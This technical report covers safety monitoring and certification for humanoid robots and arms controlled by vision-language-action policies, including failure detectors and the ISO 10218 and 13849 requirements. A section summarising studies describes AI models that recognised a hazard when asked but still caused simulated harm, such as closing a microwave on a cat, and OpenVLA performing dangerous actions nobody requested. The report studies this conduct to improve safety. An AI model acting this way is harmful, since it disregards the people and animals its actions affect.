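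In one work cell, a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a stop message by radio. A program on the robot's computer received the message and commanded the balancing policy to bring the robot to a standstill.

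The system used for comparison is a conventional Siemens emergency-stop system. It has the same three stages but ends in two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power.

| Stage | PFH of the conventional system | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The method applies |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | The method applies |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No PFH available |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No PFH available |

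The conventional total easily meets PL e. In the humanoid cell, engineers can determine the category, diagnostic coverage, resistance to common-cause failures and PFH for the sensors and the safety controller. They have none of these for the reaction stage, where the message goes to a computer that is not safety-rated and then to a proprietary balancing policy. Without a PFH for that stage, the whole function has no performance level. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated the values for their sensors and controller either, so their study shows only which method applies.

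### How quickly the humanoid stopped

The conventional stages, from the light curtain to the radio message, take up to 0.25 s. The robot then needs up to 0.02 s to receive the message and 0.3 to 1.0 s to reach a balanced standstill. The worst-case total is 1.27 s, and about 80% of that is in the part that nobody can certify. Ding and colleagues give about 1.1 s, apparently because they count a typical radio delay of 39 ms instead of the 192 ms the system allows before it treats the connection as lost. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the difference adds about a quarter of a metre to the separation distance. The resulting distance is 2.04 m, before any allowance for the robot walking towards the person.

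They also interrupted communication while the robot was moving, using four methods, such as switching off the radio access point or disconnecting an antenna, with three trials each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s without falling. They describe this as matching their timing budget, but the budget is 1.19 s (192 ms plus a 1.0 s stop), and the slowest trial exceeded it. Twelve successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12 trials.

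Ding and colleagues left the full stopping-distance measurements and the rate of false stops to a later study. Stopping distance probably depends on when in its stride the robot receives the command. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. The shortest stop isn't necessarily the safest, because braking too hard can make the robot fall.

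The balanced standstill is difficult to classify. It has been tentatively compared to a category 1 stop, but the robot needs power to keep standing, which fits category 2 better. A true category 1 stop would have to end in a position the robot can hold without power, such as sitting.

### Stopping in a minimum-risk condition

Stopping a humanoid can mean bringing it to a minimum-risk condition, a stable state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. The term comes from road vehicles, where it might mean pulling over instead of braking to a halt in a fast lane. An active fallback has to bring the robot to that condition, so whether a stop is safe depends on the robot's state when the stop begins.

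Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define this in terms of probability. For a robot in state x, let

V(x) is the probability that the fallback reaches the minimum-risk condition within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits.

The state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. A monitor can estimate V while the robot works and start the fallback before the estimate falls below that threshold.

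In one experiment, a Unitree G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. The fallback was a learned policy meant to bring the robot to its minimum-risk condition, an upright stance with both arms in a default position. The monitor was trained on simulations that ran the fallback from different states in the task and recorded whether it succeeded. More data was then collected where the monitor made the most mistakes. This brought it close to the accuracy of a monitor trained on evenly spaced samples, with about 40% less data.

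The monitor was trained on data from the real robot and tested on five new runs of the task. It correctly identified 94.1% of the states from which the fallback would fail and 70.0% of those from which the fallback would succeed. It therefore missed about one in 17 of the states where the fallback would fail, and would have interrupted the robot unnecessarily in many others. The correct answers came from replaying the recorded states in simulation, so the test shows how well the monitor predicts simulated outcomes, not how often a real stop would fail. In a separate simulation with higher floor friction, which makes tripping more likely, the monitor's accuracy on states where the fallback would fail fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

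The fallback may be the bigger problem. It failed from about 28% of the states sampled evenly in simulation, usually because the robot's upper body hit something during the stop. This happened mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The fallback had learned to reach the upright stance without accounting for the robot's surroundings. A monitor that allowed only stoppable states would therefore interfere with the main part of the job. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the fallback where it fails, or adding another policy that first moves the robot back to a stoppable state.

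### Verifying a learned fallback

With runtime assurance, developers don't have to verify the VLA. However, a learned fallback poses the same verification problem within the safety function, and a learned monitor adds a second unverified network.

The black-box version of Simplex checks each planned stop before relying on it. This check would help only if the monitor could predict the stop accurately, which is feasible for an arm braking along a known path. For a humanoid, the outcome of the stop also depends on how its feet grip the floor, and a small error can determine whether it falls. Even a hand-written balance controller would be hard to verify, although engineers could at least read it.

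Sun and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that recognising more than 99% of unstoppable states satisfies SIL 2. At its most cautious setting, their monitor recognised 99.38% in simulation. SIL 2 does permit a failure in up to 1% of cases, but only for safety functions needed no more than about once a year. Protective stops on factory robots are needed far more often, and for them SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered unstoppable states ten times an hour and the monitor had one chance to recognise each, it would miss one about every 16 hours. Not every miss would hurt someone, but this rate is still far above the SIL 2 limit, and the monitor would also have to meet the SIL 2 process requirements. A few months later, Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, concluded more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the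 risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

Learned policies can also reduce the damage a robot takes when it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that stays inactive until a second network predicts an unavoidable fall, then moves the robot to protect its fragile parts. These movements won't necessarily protect a person standing next to the robot.

### ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1 will be the first safety standard specifically for balancing industrial robots. According to ISO's proposal for the project, existing standards are not enough because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.

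The new standard applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. The standard excludes robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, robots that people ride or wear, and any use where the public has unrestricted access. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 is to cover its integration into an application.

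In June 2026, Part 1 was a committee draft under consultation, at stage 30.20. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN is already planning a German and European edition.

An international standard for legged robots appeared in September 2026, as 李 (2026) reported for Chinese state television in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*. It is for measuring how well service robots walk, including on stairs and slopes. According to ISO's scope for an earlier draft, it is not intended for verifying safety requirements.

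### What humanoid makers do in the meantime

Makers are already selling these robots in large numbers. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that more than 50,000 humanoids would ship in 2026.

After early deployments, Agility Robotics changed how its humanoid robot, Digit, stops. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that an external safety controller created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop. In this type of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility Robotics still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its deployed robots behind physical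 barriers.

Agility's newer model, Digit 5, is meant to work alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting should help if the robot can stay seated without power, but it first has to detect the person in time and then sit down.

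Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours, which is in the range of PL a. The earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their record provides little evidence about how Digit 5 will behave next to people. Until there is better evidence, a barrier that keeps people out of the robot's reach and out of the area where it could fall is much easier to justify.

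## Detectors that watch a learned policy for failure

Distance and contact monitors check positions, speeds and forces. These all stay within their limits if the arm gently places a cracked bracket in the tray for good ones, or if it tips a kettle next to a resting hand while pouring tea, because the arm itself touches nobody. Failure detectors cover part of this gap by estimating, while the robot works, whether the policy is about to fail at its task, so that the arm can stop or call for help.

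### What the detectors read

Many detectors use the VLA's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute when turning an image into movement. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that a failing VLA's activations tend to fall in the same region across different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the activations into a failure score.

In training, SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even a good grasp before a bad placement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training its detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one.

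Out-of-distribution detectors need no failed runs. They measure how far the current activations are from those in the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x stands for the current activations, μ for their average in the training data, and Σ for how they vary together. For a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations it is from the average.

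A large distance means that the situation is unfamiliar, not that the robot is failing. The arm may handle a new green tray well, and it can drop a bracket in a familiar scene. When Park and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector on the VLA OpenVLA in simulation, its balanced accuracy was 67.0% on familiar tasks and 51.3% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score 50%.

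A third signal is disagreement among the policy's own plans. The detector can sample several movement sequences from the VLA for the same image and measure how much they differ. Drawing ten samples instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, according to Gu and colleagues. Seligmann and colleagues compare successive plans instead. If a VLA plans 50 steps, carries out ten and plans again, 40 steps of the old plan overlap with the new one. If the plans repeatedly differ over these shared steps, the policy is probably failing or about to fail. If the plans agree on reaching for the wrong bracket, the detector would not raise an alarm.

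Attention can reveal some of those mistakes. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates which parts of the image influence the VLA's next movement and adds up the influence of each object. For "put the bowl on the plate", the detector tracks the shares of influence from the named objects, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It compares how these shares change over time with how they changed in a successful run, stretching time where one run is slower, and stops the arm if the two differ too much for three seconds.

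In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) estimate a policy's progress from its activations. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, and fit a linear formula that predicts this fraction from the activations. If successful runs take 20 s on average, the formula should give about 0.5 after 10 s. If it gives 0.8, the run is well behind and the detector may raise an alarm.

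The simplest detectors use only the stream of movement commands. In simulation, Gupta found that failing policies often move back and forth. Gupta tested two detectors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The rate of direction reversals had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.93 for three policies. Counting violations of a speed limit, a common check in robot software, had an AUROC of only 0.41 to 0.69. Gupta calculated both scores over whole runs, so the figures don't measure how early an alarm would come.

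Most of these detectors judge what is already happening, but *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores each short movement sequence before the arm carries it out and has the VLA generate another if the score is poor. In simulation, it let through 2% of invalid sequences and raised average task success from 30.8% to 37.6%. Each check took 184 ms. A sequence counted as invalid if a value estimate from reinforcement learning fell below a threshold, so the 2% does not measure how often the detector missed a danger.

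### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when somebody chooses a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses it from successful runs. Suppose the arm completes n successful runs, and the integrator notes the highest failure score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest of these scores, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

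This works because, if the next successful run is the same kind of run as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by score. It causes a false alarm only if its score is above the threshold, which puts it in one of the top five places. The probability is therefore 5%, however the scores are distributed. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula would put the threshold above every recorded score.

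The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the integrator might have collected. With any one set, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The rate is also per run, so an arm that picks a bracket every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour, would stop needlessly about nine times an hour even at exactly 5%.

Calibration does not use failed runs, so it puts no limit on how many failures the detector misses. A detector that gave each run a random score would also have a 5% false-alarm rate after calibration, but it would miss 95% of failures.

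The bound also assumes that the next run is like the earlier ones (exchangeability). New lamps above the bench, for example, could raise all the scores and cause more false alarms, or lower them and cause the detector to miss more failures. Gu and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrate the detector on tasks it was trained on and then test it on others. These tests are useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover the new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating detectors with deliberately altered examples makes them more robust to such changes.

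Reusing data can also break the guarantee. Darwish and colleagues used the same successful runs to define normal behaviour and to set the threshold, and they state that no strict bound applies to the result. When they used separate runs for each step, as the bound requires, detection for one of their four policies fell from 87% to 76%.

### What the detectors caught

The table shows results from two sets of simulated tests. Darwish and colleagues ran each policy on 130 reworded instructions for ten kitchen tasks, with a limit of 20 s per run. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 600 runs of six tasks, and half of the runs were failures.

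| Detector | Policy | Failures detected | False alarms | Typical time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM (attention) | OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OGAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| OGAM | UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| OGAM | π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |
| Progress Probes | π0.5 | 64% | 5% | 60% of the way through |

In total, OGAM missed 12 of 118 failures. In most of the missed cases, the policy attended to the right object but mishandled it. The perfect score for π0.5 is based on only 11 failures, so the true miss rate could be above 20%. Progress Probes had caught none of the failures by the end of the first quarter of a run, and 19% by halfway. This delay is probably hard to avoid, because a lag in progress takes time to build up.

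Results vary more on real robots. Park and colleagues tested their detector on an xArm 6, a six-joint arm, controlled by π0.5, which succeeded in just over 60% of runs. On tasks the detector had not seen, its balanced accuracy was 91.4% for handling cubes and 97.2% for kitchen tasks. For the cubes, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate therefore add up to about 17%. These figures are averages over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are much looser than a production line would tolerate.

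Bhardwaj and colleagues ran π0.5 on a Franka arm for 120 runs across six tasks. Their detector distinguished normal moments from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.78. For pouring coffee beans without spilling, the task most like pouring tea, it scored 0.26, which is worse than guessing. They suggest a few spilled beans change too little of the image to affect the activations. Oddly, the score for the same task rose to 0.84 when they trained the detector only on other tasks. With 20 runs per task, neither score is very reliable.

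### Why a detector cannot count as a safety function

Suppose the VLA fails at one pick in 50, or 3.6 times an hour, and the detector misses a tenth of these failures, as OGAM did. If one missed failure in 1,000 is dangerous, the arm makes a dangerous, undetected mistake about every 2,700 hours, roughly 370 times the rate PL d allows. The comparison is rough because the one in 1,000 is a guess, but a better estimate would not close so large a gap.

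To meet the same limit, the detector could miss at most one dangerous failure in 3,600. Showing this with 95% confidence would require a test in which it caught every one of about 10,800 dangerous failures. OGAM's test contained 118 failures, few of which would have hurt anyone.

The alarms also come too late. OGAM ignores the first two seconds of a run and then requires three seconds of sustained deviation, so it cannot stop the arm in the first five seconds. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s can reach anyone at the bench in less than a second. In Gu and colleagues' real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

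Even faster and more accurate detectors would still detect task failure rather than danger to people. Researchers label a run a success if the robot completes the task. If the arm grazes the worker's wrist but still delivers the bracket, the run counts as a success, and the detector may learn that such a movement is normal. Dropping a bracket into an empty bin counts as a failure, though it endangers nobody.

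### What a detector is still good for

A detector can reduce how often the protective stop has to act. A failing VLA may keep moving a bracket for 20 s, and the stop must work each time the bracket swings towards the worker. Darwish and colleagues describe one run in which a policy was handling the wrong object and OGAM stopped it after 5 s, avoiding 15 s of pointless movement. Stopping early makes the worker a little safer, but the integrator cannot use it to claim a lower required performance level.

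An early alarm can also bring a person to help before the situation is beyond repair. How often this works depends on what the robot can do next. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored saved moments from 66 failed simulated runs and let the robot try again from each. Only 14 runs had a saved moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of success by simply continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could first back away and, if necessary, let go of the object.

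The same study is the best argument against stopping at every alarm. If each alarm makes the robot reset and start over, even a detector that recognises every failure immediately can raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the needless resets take more time than it saves. The usual 5% target is above this limit, and none of the real detectors in the comparison did better than never intervening.

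The break-even rate depends heavily on how often the policy fails. Suppose an alarm saves 10 s of a failed pick and a false alarm costs 20 s. If one pick in 50 fails, the integrator can afford false alarms in about

(0.02 × 10) / (0.98 × 20) ≈ 1%

of successful picks. If one pick in five fails, the figure is 12.5%. A detector therefore saves the most time with a poor policy, and the better the VLA becomes, the harder it is to justify stopping for each alarm. This calculation counts only time. If a failed pick could break an expensive part, more false alarms would be worth accepting.

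The integrator can also record the alarms without stopping the arm. This takes almost no computing time, since Bhardwaj and colleagues' detector needs less than a tenth of a millisecond per check. At 180 picks an hour and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, about nine false alarms an hour are normal. If there are 30 alarms in the first hour after the factory changes its gloves, the VLA is probably receiving images unlike those in its training data, and the integrator has a reason to test it again. Few alarms are weaker evidence that the images still resemble the training data, because a change can also lower the detector's scores.

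### Hazards that depend on meaning

When someone asks for tea and the arm pours it next to a hand, the arm may be succeeding at its task. The policy attends to the cup, progresses normally and moves the arm smoothly, so every detector described above could miss the danger. The danger depends on what the objects are, since cold water from the same kettle would be harmless.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *HazardArena*, a benchmark of paired scenes. Both scenes in a pair require the same movement, but only one is dangerous. They found that training a VLA on the safe scenes makes it more skilful but doesn't ensure that it avoids the dangerous ones.

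*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLAs in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the way of the door. It also tested twelve general-purpose vision-language models, which controlled the robot through commands like "pick" and "place" and, unlike the VLAs, could refuse in words. In a separate test, these models were shown the same scenes and asked only whether following the instruction would be risky.

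| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| π0.5, as released | not asked | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5, after further training | not asked | 0% | 34.6% |

The VLAs look safer than some of the larger models mainly because they could rarely carry out their instructions. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it became more capable and caused more harm. VLAs learn by imitating completed tasks, so nothing in their training teaches them to refuse a task.

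The larger models usually identified the danger when asked about it, but in about half of the harmful runs their written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. They caused harm most often when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the image showed the danger (49.7% of runs, compared with 25.2% when the wording revealed it). Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the overall rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

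This suggests having a separate model judge each instruction before the VLA starts. It would probably catch many dangerous requests, but Chang and colleagues asked the risk question only about hazardous scenes, so we can't tell from their figures how often such a judge would also block harmless work. Every hazard in their scenes was also visible from the start, whereas at a shared table the hand may arrive when the kettle is already tilting. A vision-language model that Park and colleagues used as a monitor during execution took 2.3 s per judgement, in which time a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 3.7 m.

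Screening requests cannot help when the VLA does something it wasn't asked to do. Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 new combinations of familiar actions and objects. In 43 runs it performed or attempted a task from its training instead, and 13 runs produced a hazard that was not in the instruction. When told to put the rack in the stove, for example, it switched the stove on and left it unattended.

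For now, the dependable protection against such hazards is to keep them out of the robot's reach. An arm that can reach only cold, deburred brackets cannot scald anyone, no matter what instruction it receives or how badly it misinterprets it. This restriction removes much of the flexibility for which the integrator chose a VLA.

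## Mapping a monitor onto ISO 10218 and ISO 13849

Before the bracket-sorting arm can go into service, its integrator has to describe the monitor in the standards' terms. ISO 10218-2 determines which safety functions the cell needs and how reliable each must be, and ISO 13849-1 sets out how to demonstrate that reliability. Neither standard treats a runtime monitor as a single item, so its parts fall under several safety functions.

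### Assessing a policy that can command anything

The risk assessment treats the VLA as able to command anything the hardware can do. ISO 12100 also requires assessors to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Hartmann and colleagues list among the additions to the new Part 1 of ISO 10218. With a VLA, this includes whatever the worker might type. For example, "Hand me that bracket" is a natural request, but the robot would move a sharp edge towards a hand to fulfil it.

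The VLA controls the gripper as well as the joints, so it could also drop a bracket. A 100 g bracket that falls 30 cm lands with about 0.29 J. If it lands on a hand resting on the bench, that energy is roughly 15 times the limit that SARA shield applies to an edge on a clamped hand. Stopping the arm would not stop a falling bracket. The integrator could remove the brackets' sharp edges, have the arm carry the brackets lower, or add a safety function that keeps the gripper closed unless it is over a tray.

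Limits that do not depend on the VLA can narrow the assessment. If the robot's controller caps the speed at 1.0 m/s and keeps the arm inside a box above the bench, the assessor can ignore faster movements and movements outside the box. But every limit the assessment relies on becomes a safety function with its own required performance level.

### Naming the safety functions

For the arm at the table, the list might be:

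- Protective stop: the arm stops when speed and separation monitoring (SSM) finds the worker too close.
- Speed limit monitoring: the arm stops if any part of it exceeds 1.0 m/s.
- Motion limiting: the arm stops before it leaves its box.
- Monitored standstill: the power goes off if a stopped arm starts to move.
- Restart interlock: the arm stays still until the conditions for a restart hold.
- Emergency stop: anyone at the bench can stop the arm with a button.
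- Load holding: the gripper keeps its bracket during a stop or a power failure.

The integrator then writes a specification for each function. For the protective stop, it could require that in automatic mode, whenever an object is closer to the arm than the required separation distance, the arm starts to brake within 0.15 s, slows at 2.5 m/s² or more, and then holds a monitored standstill. It could also require the mechanical brakes to engage if the power fails, and allow the arm to resume once the distance has been sufficient for two seconds. None of these requirements refers to the VLA, so a tester can check them without knowing what the VLA will do.

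### Default performance levels

The 2011 edition required PL d with a category 3 structure for nearly every safety function. Annex C of the new Part 2 gives each function its own default level. IBF Solutions publishes an extract:

| Safety function | Status | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
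| Enabling function | Conditional | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Speed stays within a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The enabling function uses a hand-held switch that allows movement only in its middle position, so the robot stops whether a frightened operator lets go or squeezes hard.

The extract has no rows for SSM or power and force limiting (PFL). PL d is the sensible working assumption for both. SSM triggers a protective stop, Part 1 requires PL d for the safety functions of all but the weakest robots, and Hartmann and colleagues count SSM and PFL among those functions. The integrator should confirm the levels in Annex C before choosing components.

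A designer can depart from the defaults. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says that the final drafts required robot manufacturers to use the levels listed in Part 1. Under Part 2, a designer could instead derive the level from a comprehensive risk assessment. Any method that satisfied ISO 12100 was allowed, but it had to use the risk parameters and thresholds in the annex, which were meant to give similar results for similar cells. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, but the contents list in BSI's edition marks it as normative, so it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

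The parameters include injury severity, exposure to the hazard, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding it, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025). The worker's hands are near the gripper all day, and a sudden swing is hard to dodge. In the simpler risk graph in ISO 13849-1, these conditions lead to PL c if the worst likely injury heals, but to PL e if it is permanent, such as a crushed finger joint.

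Arguing for less than the default is difficult with a VLA. Someone who has worked beside a conventional robot for a month knows where it will go next and can keep clear. A robot controlled by a VLA may take a different path each time, which makes a dangerous movement harder to avoid and possibly more likely.

### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 has lighter requirements for robots that are light, weak, and slow. In a Class I robot, the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the arm can press with at most 50 N, and the tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other industrial robots are in Class II, which requires PL d or SIL 2.

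A speed limit cannot put a robot in Class I. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that the three values describe what the arm can do with no safety function restraining it. An arm that can move at 1.0 m/s is therefore in Class II even if a safety-rated limit holds it to 0.25 m/s.

Class I does not make an application safe either. Ferraro and colleagues, of the Italian accident insurance institute INAIL, note that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body part the Mainz researchers tested. They also point out that the contact area for the force test is given inconsistently, as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. Over 0.5 cm², 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², but a bracket that touches the skin over 0.1 cm² would produce 500 N/cm² at the same force. The class describes the bare arm, so the integrator still has to assess the gripper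 and what it carries.

The lower level can also limit safety functions that the integrator builds later. For example, one protective stop might have to halt both a Class I arm, whose stop has PL b, and a gripper, whose stop has PL c. Both stops have to work, so if the integrator has no PFH values for them, the combined function reaches PL b at most. Ferraro and colleagues write that the integrator can reach a higher level by improving the weaker part or by adding a safety function outside the robot's own controller.

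### Choosing the architecture

The protective stop consists of a sensor that locates the worker, logic that compares distances, and the part of the drive system that stops the arm. The VLA's commands pass through the logic to reach the motors, but the VLA must not be able to change the logic or its settings.

A category 3 structure usually needs two channels so that no single fault disables the safety function. Category 2 has one channel and separate equipment that tests it. Under ISO 13849-1, these tests generally have to run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed. If the worker's hands stop the arm every 30 s, the equipment has to test the channel at least once every 0.3 s.

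Part 1 now offers three ways to reach the level for Class II robots, which KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) lists:

- PL d with category 3
- SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means that the function survives any single fault
- SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷

According to Ferraro and colleagues, the PFH limit also makes PL d possible with a category 2 structure. KEBA, which makes robot controllers, asks whether single-channel safety systems will now appear in robotics. Such systems would make a complex monitor cheaper, since a second channel can require a second computer to repeat the same calculation.

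### Adding up the PFH

With illustrative values, the PFH sum for the protective stop might look like this:

| Part of the protective stop | PFH |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logic | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drive stop | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **3.3 × 10⁻⁷** |

The total is one dangerous failure in about 3 million hours, which is within PL d. It would also meet the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ limit if the integrator applied that limit to the whole function. However, the function can't have a higher PL than its weakest part, so a sensor with PL c would limit it to PL c, however small the total.

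The sensor accounts for 91% of the total. Making the logic ten times as reliable would lower the total only to 3.21 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the sensor with the ADAR ultrasonic sensor, which has a certified PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, would lower it to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. If the bench needed two of the original sensors, one for each side, the total would rise to 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. That is still within PL d but above 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, so the integrator would need one of the fault-tolerant structures.

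The value for the drive stop depends on how often the monitor intervenes. Ding and colleagues explain that engineers calculate the failure rate of contactors, the switches that cut the power, from the number of operations they last. If 10% of one type have failed dangerously after 1.3 million operations, and the arm uses them to stop every 30 s for 2,000 hours a year, they operate 240,000 times a year and the factory has to replace them after 5.4 years. Stops that leave the motor power on avoid most of this wear.

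If the integrator replaces the sensor with an unrated camera and a person-detecting network, the replacement has no PFH. The logic and drive stop keep their values, but the total is unknown, so the protective stop has no performance level.

The camera can still trigger additional stops from outside the safety function. Ding and colleagues fitted their humanoid with a laser-based sensor that stops it for obstacles, but left this stop out of their safety argument because they had not established its PL, diagnostic coverage or independence.

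### The monitor, part by part

The table pairs each part of the monitor with the requirements it must meet. The clause numbers come from BSI's edition of ISO 10218-2.

| Monitor part | Safety function | Standard | Evidence | Unresolved point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Detecting the worker for SSM | ISO 10218-2, 5.8.6 and 5.14.5; IEC 61496 or IEC TS 62998 | Certificate with PL, PFH, detection capability and response time | PFH leaves out people whom a working sensor misses |
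| Prediction | Separation distance for SSM | ISO 10218-2, Annex L; ISO 13855 | Measured stopping distances and a fixed approach speed | How suddenly a worker can change speed or direction |
| Decision | Triggering the protective stop | ISO 10218-2, 5.5 and 5.6.3; ISO 13849-1 | Specification, reviewed code and longest response time | A proof of the algorithm does not cover the program that runs it |
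| Switch | Blocking the VLA's commands | ISO 10218-2, 5.5.4; ISO 13849-1 | Tests that inject faults and try to bypass it | Faults in shared computers, networks or power supplies |
| Fallback | Protective stop and monitored standstill | ISO 10218-2, 5.6.3 and 5.5.8; IEC 60204-1 | Stopping tests with the heaviest load; PFH of the drive stop | A stationary arm can still trap a hand |
| Parameters | Speed, motion, separation and contact limits | ISO 10218-2, 5.5.5, 6.3.2 and Annex M | Checksum and a signed record of the settings | Contact limits for sharp edges |

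A monitor's prediction of human movement is the hardest part to match with the standards. A monitor that computes reachable sets from a fixed approach speed makes the same kind of assumption as the formula in Annex L, so an integrator can present it as a more detailed version of that calculation. If a monitor shortens the separation distance by predicting the worker's next movement, the integrator would need evidence about how people move.

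Integrators have more discretion over contact limits, because Annex M, which contains the limits, and Annex N, on validating PFL applications, are informative. But Clause 6.3.3 covers verifying the biomechanical limits, so an integrator can't simply skip the measurements.

### What a research monitor would need

Parma and colleagues' separation controller is a Python program on a desktop computer. Developers would have to change almost everything except the mathematics before an integrator could claim PL d for it.

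The hardware would need known failure rates and a way to detect its own faults. If a bit flips in the memory that holds the worker's position, an ordinary desktop computer may keep using the wrong value. Suitable controllers exist, such as one from Kendrion that the company describes as certified to SIL 3 and PL e, with a software library that monitors a robot's motion, forces and zones.

The program would also need a guaranteed response time, which its low rate of missed deadlines does not provide. Python can pause to free memory, and the operating system can give another program priority. After a missed deadline, the program would have to brake instead of repeating its last command.

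The solver and every library it uses would become part of the safety function. Developers would probably rewrite them in a restricted form of a language such as C, so that they could trace each requirement to a few lines of code and test those lines. The inputs would have to come from rated sensors. KEBA considers development times of several years, including certification, "not unusual" for functional safety and cybersecurity.

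It would be cheaper to leave the optimisation in Python and have a small safety-rated program check the result. Checking a command is much simpler than finding the best one for a six-joint arm, which requires a solver. The rated program adds how far the arm could travel before stopping to how far the worker could travel in the same time, and compares the total with the measured distance between them. If the total is too large, or no command arrives, the program brakes the arm, so a crash in the Python program would not endanger anyone.

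However, the rated program would have to allow for the worker approaching at 1.6 m/s at any moment. It would therefore stop an arm moving at 1.0 m/s when the worker is the usual 1.48 m away. The integrator could keep the smoother movements but would lose the shorter distances, which were most of the prediction's benefit.

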